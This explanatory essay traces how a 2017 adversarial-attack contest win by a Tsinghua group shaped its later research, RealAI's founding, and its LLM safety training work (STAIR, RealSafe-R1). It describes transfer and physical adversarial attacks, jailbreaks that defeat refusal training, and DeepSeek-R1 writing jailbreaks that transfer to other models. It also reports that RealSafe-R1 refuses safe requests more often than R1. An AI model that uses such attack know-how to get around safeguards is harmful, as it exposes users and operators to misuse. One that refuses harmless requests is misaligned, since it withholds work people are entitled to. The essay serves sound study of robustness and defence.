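RealAI's commercial interest matters most for the phone test. The company sells AI security, and alongside the results it recommended that face recognition apps add modules to detect adversarial examples. It therefore had more reason to publicise successful attacks than failed ones. The Bard study also lists RealAI as an affiliation, but the group published its altered images on a public page, *Attack Bard*, and invited others to try them on more models. This let outsiders check the work, and OpenAI used it.

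A bank or phone maker could not judge the threat of an attack from its success rate alone, even if that rate were reliable. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the real threat of such attacks is never easy to assess, despite the many published methods. An attacker also needs skill, a suitable photograph and an opportunity, which laboratory tests don't measure. RealAI said that the core algorithm was difficult to develop, but warned that the attack would become much easier if someone released the algorithm publicly.

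An unnamed researcher quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* complained that most papers in the field describe attacks and only a few investigate defences. The Bard study spends only a few paragraphs on defence. It describes adversarial training as too computationally demanding for very large models and suggests first cleaning images with a diffusion model, an approach the group had already shown to be weaker than reported.

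### RealAI and its ties to Tsinghua

RealAI started in July 2018 with the backing of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a notice from the Chinese investment news service 投中网. That was nine months after the contest deadline. Zhu Jun was a co-founder, and Tian Tian is the chief executive.

The company and the laboratory overlap. Research papers from 2023 and 2025 list both Tsinghua and RealAI as affiliations for Dong and Zhu, and the company has run contests jointly with the institute. It is therefore hard to tell which of the two produced a given piece of work, and the academic papers are not fully independent evidence for the company's products.

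RealAI's product for testing the security of AI models is called RealSafe, a name the Tsinghua group once used for ARES. The shared name suggests close cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the product and ARES had any code in common.

Little public information is available about RealAI's customers. In *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, Sun (2024) reports Tian's statement that the company had served more than 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't include names or separate customers for robustness testing from customers for other products.

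In the coverage of RealAI, no founder says that the 2017 victory led to the company, though such a statement would be valuable evidence of the victory's influence. Sun's article gives Tian's reasons for working on AI safety at some length without mentioning the contest. The notice from 投中网 traces the company to the Tsinghua institute and to the aim of building a "third generation" of AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The omission is only weak evidence that the contest was unimportant, because short news items about a product launch or a funding round would not necessarily mention a contest from years before. The coverage does show that the company could explain its purpose to investors and customers without mentioning the victory.

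### Detecting synthetic media

In June 2024 RealAI launched RealBelieve, which is meant to detect AI-generated text, images, video and audio. Users can upload files or install a browser extension that warns them while they browse. It can also check whether a face in a live video stream is genuine. Sun's article calls it the first product to do this in real time, but gives no accuracy figures. The product was still in beta.

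Such a tool had an obvious market. In February 2024, an employee of a Hong Kong company had lost HK$200 million of its money to fraudsters who used a deepfake of a senior manager in a video conference. The technical connection to the 2017 contest is looser, because deepfakes deceive people and the contest's images deceived classifiers. But a deepfake detector is itself a classifier that someone could try to fool with an adversarial example, so experience with attacks is useful to a company that sells detectors.

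### Teaching language models to reason about safety

Large language models raised a similar problem, because jailbreaks can defeat their training to refuse harmful requests. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary safety training is too shallow because the model mainly learns to begin its answer with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets past those first few words, the model is likely to continue with the harmful answer. The paper lists its senior authors, Dong and Zhu, under both Tsinghua and RealAI.

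STAIR trains a model to reason about the risks of a request before it answers. The training has two stages, and an optional third stage uses extra computation when the model is in use.

First, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 20,000 answers as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and trained the model on the rewritten answers to teach it this format.

Second, the model improves on its own reasoning. For each request, a program explores a tree of possible reasoning steps and follows the branches to final answers. The model then rates each answer for helpfulness, H, and for safety, S, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The program combines the two ratings into one reward:

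R = S · H + 2S

This is the same as S · (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always at least 1, the reward is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. Some invented ratings show the effect:

| Answer | Safety S | Helpfulness H | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain refusal | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
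| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers the reward of a harmful one, because detailed instructions for something dangerous are worse than vague ones. The program passes the rewards back up the tree, so each reasoning step gets credit for the answers it leads to. It then trains the model to prefer the better of two steps that follow the same earlier reasoning. The team repeated this process three times.

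In the optional third stage, a second model trained on the same trees scores reasoning while the system is in use. The system can then write several answers and pick the best, or keep only the most promising lines of reasoning as it goes.

The team tested STAIR on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 7 billion. The main safety test combined StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, with two of the most effective jailbreak methods. On a scale where 1 is best, the trained Llama model scored 0.88, 0.15 more than the best competing method. Searching for better answers at the time of use raised this to 0.94, about level with Claude 3.5, a leading commercial model of the time. The models also became more useful, and in a general test against GPT-4, the Llama model's win rate rose by 13 percentage points and the Qwen model's by 6.

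Two jailbreak methods, even strong ones, are a narrow test. Zaremba and colleagues used 35 jailbreaks on the same kind of requests and, for each request, averaged only the worst 10% of o1's responses. That is closer to an attacker who tries many methods and keeps the best, the kind of attacker against which TSAIL's 2017 defence did so badly.

STAIR's evaluation also covers only the final answer. If the model spells out something dangerous in its reasoning and then refuses, the refusal still counts as safe. An operator can hide the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. Wu and colleagues' finding about visible reasoning steps suggests this is a real weakness, although they did not test STAIR.

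### RealSafe-R1

The open model DeepSeek-R1 was an obvious candidate for safety training. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly equal to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It acknowledges that jailbreaks can make the model produce dangerous content and that further training by users can weaken its safeguards. An independent study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta, so transfer between models is a problem for text as well as images.

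*RealSafe-R1* (2025) presents safer versions of R1 in several sizes. They were trained on reasoning that R1 wrote when instructed to refuse harmful requests. Because this data is close to R1's usual style, training on it is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with SafeChain, another safety-trained variant of R1.

| Test | RealSafe-R1 | SafeChain |
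|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT without jailbreaks, harmfulness (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.73 | 90.07 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.57 | 40.48 |

The harmfulness score of zero is impressive, but it was measured on undisguised requests, so it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker. HGD's good results against oblivious attacks had the same limitation. The mathematics scores support the paper's claim that safety training need not harm reasoning. However, RealSafe-R1 refused more often than the original R1 on safe requests as well as unsafe ones, and refusing harmless questions makes a model less useful even if it is still good at mathematics.

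These models also help to explain a claim on Dong's Tsinghua page that the group's reasoning method has been "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1". The claim more likely refers to safety training that the group later carried out on R1 than to DeepSeek's own use of the method, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the STAIR paper appeared in February.

### The 2026 funding

In July 2026 RealAI completed two funding rounds, B1 and B2, totaling several hundred million yuan (tens of millions of US dollars). The investors listed by 投中网 include Xinglian Capital, a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. The alumni fund adds a financial tie to the university community.

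RealAI plans to spend the money mainly on developing safe and trustworthy large-model systems and deploying them in industry. It hopes to open a new market by getting companies to use such models widely in their critical operations. Tian had made the business case two years earlier, when he told Sun that large models still had very few serious applications because nobody would trust them until someone solved the safety problem.

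## What the written record says about the contest's influence

The attack paper, Dong's thesis and Dong's two university web pages show that the 2017 contest supplied much of the material for the group's work on transfer attacks, but none of them says that the victory changed anyone's plans. The evidence that the contest led to the benchmarks is weaker, because Dong gives a different reason for them, and the evidence that it led to the tests on commercial products is weaker still.

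### Research before the deadline

Pang and Zhu were studying robustness before the contest began. They and one colleague posted a paper on robust training in June 2017, about a month before the launch. The organisers had announced the contest only in May, so the research was almost certainly under way by then. The paper appears to be an early version of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, which Pang published at NeurIPS 2018 with Dong added as a co-author.

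Dong's first paper on adversarial examples is harder to separate from the contest. Dong, Su Hang, Zhu and two colleagues posted *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* in August 2017, between the first two development rounds. But it has an obvious source in an earlier paper on making networks easier to interpret, which Dong, Su, Zhu and Zhang Bo had published at the computer vision conference CVPR that summer. Dong seems to have come to adversarial examples as a tool for interpreting networks.

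Dong returns to this subject in the thesis, with an experiment on the image classifier VGG-16. Researchers often study what an artificial neuron has learned by collecting the images that activate it most. For neuron 147, the top ordinary photographs all showed birds, which suggests that it detects birds. But the top adversarial images had nothing to do with birds, so the neuron was evidently responding to something other than what a person would call a bird.

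Dong's remedy was to add a second term to the loss used in adversarial training:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i max_{δ_i} [J(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) + w · ‖f′_θ(x_i + δ_i) − f′_θ(x_i)‖²]

Here f′_θ(x) stands for the network's internal features and w sets the weight of the new term. The first term penalises wrong labels, as usual, and the second penalises any change an attack makes to the internal features, even when the label stays correct. After this training, each neuron in Dong's examples responded to the same kind of object in both sets of images. The evidence is pictures for a few selected neurons, which illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

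Training for HGD, the team's winning defence, also compared a classifier's internal responses to two versions of an image, but it adjusted a denoiser rather than the classifier. This similarity suggests that the defence fitted well with the group's other interests. It doesn't establish which idea came first, because the results in the thesis come from a 2020 journal article.

The team was already studying adversarial examples before the contest, but neither of the two early papers was mainly about fooling a model that the attacker cannot see. The contest may therefore have introduced the team to transfer attacks.

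### Dong's change of subject

Dong's publications changed abruptly after the contest. The table counts the papers on Dong's Tsinghua University homepage by the year given there. The last column covers papers on adversarial examples and defences against them, but not related threats such as tampering with training data.

| Year | All papers | On adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 0 |
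| 2017 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 6 | 5 |
| 2019 | 7 | 4 |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | 6 | 4 |

Three of the five papers from 2018 describe the 2017 contest or its winning programs. A fourth describes the 2018 NeurIPS contest, and the fifth is Pang's paper on detection. The break would look slightly less sharp if the August preprint counted as a 2017 paper, but the homepage lists only its 2019 workshop version.

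An outsider looking at Dong's record in the summer of 2017 would probably have predicted a career in compression or interpretability. The British Machine Vision Conference nominated Dong's 2017 paper on compressing neural networks for its best paper award. Li Jianguo of Intel Labs China, where Dong was an intern that year, co-wrote both that paper and the attack paper. After the contest, compression became a secondary subject for Dong, with two more papers in 2019.

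This is good evidence that something redirected Dong's research in 2017, but the contest is not the only possible cause. Dong also started a doctorate that year, and new doctoral students often change subject. Even if the contest caused the change, taking part might have been enough, without winning.

Winning could have mattered more for whether Dong stayed with the subject. In April 2019 VALSE, a Chinese computer vision forum, gave the attack paper its annual award for an outstanding student paper. That December, Tsinghua's computer science department gave Dong and Pang a scholarship for their research on adversarial robustness. Both awards were for research rather than the contest, but the paper's readers would have known from its abstract about the two first places in the attack tracks.

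Dong already had support and an interest in competitions before the victory. In September 2017, before the contest's final deadline, the university gave Dong a fellowship that went to only two students in the department. Dong had also been on a team that came second in the 2016 KDD Cup, a data mining contest, with a program that predicted the acceptance of research papers.

### The contest in Dong's thesis

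Dong's 2021 thesis is the longest account by a team member of how the later projects fit together. Its first technical chapter covers the attack that won two tracks but never mentions the contest. The original paper on the attack reported the wins in its abstract and described the contest settings in a separate section.

In the introduction, Dong instead justifies black-box research by what a real attacker can see. Someone trying to get past a phone's face unlock, for example, has no access to the model and so cannot calculate its gradient. The chapter on the winning attack starts from a technical problem, the trade-off between an attack's success on its surrogate model and its transfer to other models.

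In the next chapter, on smoothed gradients, Dong takes the test images and three defences from the contest and identifies the defences by their rank. The chapter describes HGD only as the winner of the defence track, without mentioning that it came from Dong's own team. The chapters on face recognition, adversarial training and the benchmark do not mention the contest.

At the end, Dong lists the three first places under academic competitions and dates them December 9, 2017, the day after the presentations. Dong lists no other competition there, although Dong's homepage gives results from five later ones held during the doctorate, so the 2017 win was evidently the one Dong most wanted examiners to see.

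In the acknowledgements, Dong comes closest to explaining the choice of subject. Dong writes that Zhu provided careful guidance at the start of the doctorate and helped Dong find a research direction of interest. Su Hang helped settle the direction and plan the work. Su was not on the contest team but had written papers with Dong since 2016, and is a co-author of all six papers on which the thesis's technical chapters are based.

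This only somewhat favours the supervisors' choices over the victory as an explanation, because people rarely thank a competition in their acknowledgements. Zhu was also on the contest team, and Dong's doctorate began during the contest's last months, so Zhu's guidance may well have included the suggestion to enter, or to carry on afterwards.

The official assessments at the end of the thesis do not mention the contest either. Zhu wrote one, and the examining committee that issued the other included Hu and Zhang Bo. Both assessments cover the thesis's scientific contributions, so their writers had little reason to discuss how the work began. Dong also had little reason to do so in the thesis itself, which follows the usual order of problem, method and result. His silence is therefore weak evidence against the contest's influence, but the claim that the victory set the direction of the research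 still lacks support from Dong, the person best placed to give it.

### What became of the team

Pang kept working on robustness but did not follow the contest's attack tracks. Dong's homepage lists six papers from 2018 to 2022 with Pang as first author. Five are about training robust models or detecting adversarial examples, and the sixth is about tampering with training data. The most recent, from 2022, proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, close to the subject Pang was already working on by June 2017. Pang's career would probably have been much the same without the victory.

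Liao and Liang, who led the work on the winning defence, last appear on Dong's list in 2018, as co-authors of the contest papers. Neither was on the teams that Dong entered in later competitions. They may have continued in the field with other people, but the six did not stay together after their triple victory.

Hu's later physical attacks, which used printed textures and clothing, moved furthest from the contest. Such a pattern has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle, and despite printing that may not reproduce its colours accurately. Infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern that relies only on colour does not work against them.

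A common way to deal with changing conditions, which Dong describes in the thesis, is to simulate many of them and raise the average loss:

max E_T[J(f(T(x_adv)), y)]

Here T is a random change such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, and E_T is the average over such changes. The attacker gives up the best result under any one condition to get a pattern that works under most of them. The winning attack similarly averaged over several models, but its images didn't have to work when photographed.

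Hu's work and that of Dong and Zhu have since become more similar. Dong's homepage lists papers from 2022 on three-dimensional adversarial objects in the physical world, and from 2023 on textured 3D shapes that fool face recognition. In 2024 Dong and Hu published together again, on adversarial images generated from written descriptions. In the thesis, Dong had named physical attacks as a priority for future work because they posed a more realistic threat and existing ones were hard to reproduce when conditions changed. The former teammates thus came to study physical attacks separately, although the contest had not covered them. Growing interest in real applications explains this better than their shared victory in 2017.

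### What became of the rivals

The best comparison is with Cihang Xie's team, which came second in the defence track. It published its improved transfer attack in March 2018, a year before the Tsinghua group published gradient smoothing, and then turned to adversarial training. Xie's team had the same experience of the contest as TSAIL, except for winning, and still took very similar steps. This is strong evidence that a team didn't need to win to continue working on transfer attacks.

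Other leading entrants are less visible in later contests. Twenty entrants co-authored the organisers' report on the 2017 contest. Only one of them, Dong, also co-authored the report on the 2018 NeurIPS contest. Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both attack tracks, did not, and neither did the members of Akiba's team.

Dong's persistence was therefore unusual, which fits the idea that winning encouraged it. But the 2018 report lists only the people who did well, so some of the others may have entered and placed lower. Dong also belonged to a laboratory where new teammates were easy to find, while Huang had entered alone from a company. Chao Du joined Dong and Pang for contests in 2018, and Shuyu Cheng and others joined Dong later.

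In 2018 Dong, Pang and Du entered CAAD, the follow-up to the 2017 competition, with the same three tracks. They came second in targeted attack and defence and third in non-targeted attack. The group kept competing despite this disappointing result, and Dong's teams won contests in adversarial attacks in 2019, deepfakes in 2020 and robustness in 2022. By then, at least, the group's interest did not depend on coming first every time, though its members might have been less patient if they had never won.

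### The case for transfer attacks

The contest's influence is clearest in the group's work on transfer attacks. In the attack paper, Dong and colleagues set out to fool a model without knowing its design or parameters and without sending it queries, as in the contest. They present these conditions as realistic and reject an earlier method that trained a surrogate on the target's answers, because it needed the target's full confidence scores and a huge number of queries.

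The group soon changed its mind about queries. By 2019 it had published two query-based attacks, and Dong writes in the thesis that real attackers can often query a model even if they can't see inside it. This work is closer in time and subject to the 2018 NeurIPS contest, which allowed queries, and to Dong's internship at Tencent AI Lab from July to September 2018 than to the 2017 contest. The 2017 contest's influence therefore explains the group's work on transfer attacks much better than its work on black-box attacks in general.

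The field's general turn towards black-box attacks also explains part of the transfer work. Other researchers had shown that adversarial examples transfer, and had attacked several surrogates at once, before the contest began. Given this interest, someone at Tsinghua might have taken up the problem anyway. But the contest, rather than the field's interest, explains why the group's next transfer paper used the contest's images and attacked its top three defences.

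The case that the contest shaped this work is strong, but the case that *winning* shaped it is only moderate, since every entrant could use the same images and defences. Winning drew attention to one method, the momentum attack. According to Tsinghua University's official profile of Dong, it has more than 3,600 citations and is a benchmark algorithm on platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM. The attack doubled the usual transfer rate and would have found readers anyway, but winning both attack tracks was a useful recommendation. TSAIL won one of those tracks by only half a percentage point, so against a slightly different set of opponents, Huang's method could have earned that recommendation instead.

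### The case for benchmarks

In the abstract of the attack paper, Dong and colleagues say they hope their methods "will serve as a benchmark" for evaluating models and defences. They meant that other researchers should test defences against this attack, which is a much smaller aim than building a collection of attacks, defences and measurements, although the wording looks like an early plan for the later benchmark. The abstract also reports the contest wins, so it isn't evidence that the hope came before the victory.

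Dong gives a fuller reason in the thesis. New defences kept appearing to work until someone found a better attack, so researchers needed fair and thorough tests to know whether they were making progress. Dong writes that defences such as HGD and the random resizing defence from Xie's team did well against typical attacks, but that adaptive attacks easily broke them, which showed that the models had not become more robust.

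This is a frank judgement from a co-author of the HGD paper, made two years before Dong's paper on diffusion classifiers made the same point. Dong attributes the apparent success of both defences to obscured gradients. This fits random resizing better than HGD, whose gradients were always usable.

The failures of 2018 are therefore the best-documented reason for the benchmark. The contest could plausibly have influenced the benchmark through them, since the group had won with a defence, seen others break it within months and then built a more demanding test. But Dong doesn't present this as a personal lesson. HGD is one of several examples in the passage, which a researcher who had never entered the contest could also have written.

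Other researchers had also noticed the gap that the benchmark filled. Dong notes that existing software packages did not compare defences systematically, and that the 2019 recommendations by Carlini and colleagues came without test results.

There is a moderate case that the contest influenced the benchmarks, based more on the later failure of HGD, the winning defence, than on its victory. If HGD had come fifth and then failed in the same way, the group would have had nearly the same reason to build better tests. First place may have made the failure more embarrassing, but nobody on the team has written that it did.

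### The case for commercial tests

The reasons for studying face recognition and for testing Tencent's service do not depend on the contest. In the thesis, Dong gives face recognition's wide use in payments, finance and access control, where a successful attack could do real damage, as the reason for choosing it. The test came out of the internship at Tencent.

Money and demand are another possible explanation. Dong was an intern under an NVIDIA programme from 2017 to 2020, and in the thesis thanks Microsoft Research Asia, Baidu and ByteDance for financial support. The fellowships from those three companies date from November 2019 to November 2020, after the Tencent study, so they cannot have prompted it. They may have helped the work continue, but they were awards to a successful student, not payments for security testing.

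There are also signs of official interest. A national programme for postdoctoral researchers supported Dong from 2022, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the group's AI Security Challengers Program. Both came too late to explain how the commercial work began. Chinese demand for AI security probably did more to sustain that work than to start it.

The senior researchers also had a broader programme. In 2020 Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su published an essay on a "third generation" of AI, a phrase that also describes RealAI's purpose in a notice about its funding. In the thesis, Dong cites the essay to explain that adversarial examples exist because networks learn statistical patterns in their data rather than what the objects are. Dong's long-term goal is therefore to build systems that combine learning from data with prior knowledge and logical rules. This programme connects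 the laboratory to RealAI more explicitly than the contest does. But the essay appeared two years after RealAI was founded, so it may describe a direction that the group had already taken.

The case for influence is weak here. Dong's internship is enough to explain the face recognition study, and RealAI's public account of its origins doesn't mention the contest. Influence is still possible, since RealAI started nine months after the contest deadline and a triple victory would have helped its founders convince investors and customers.
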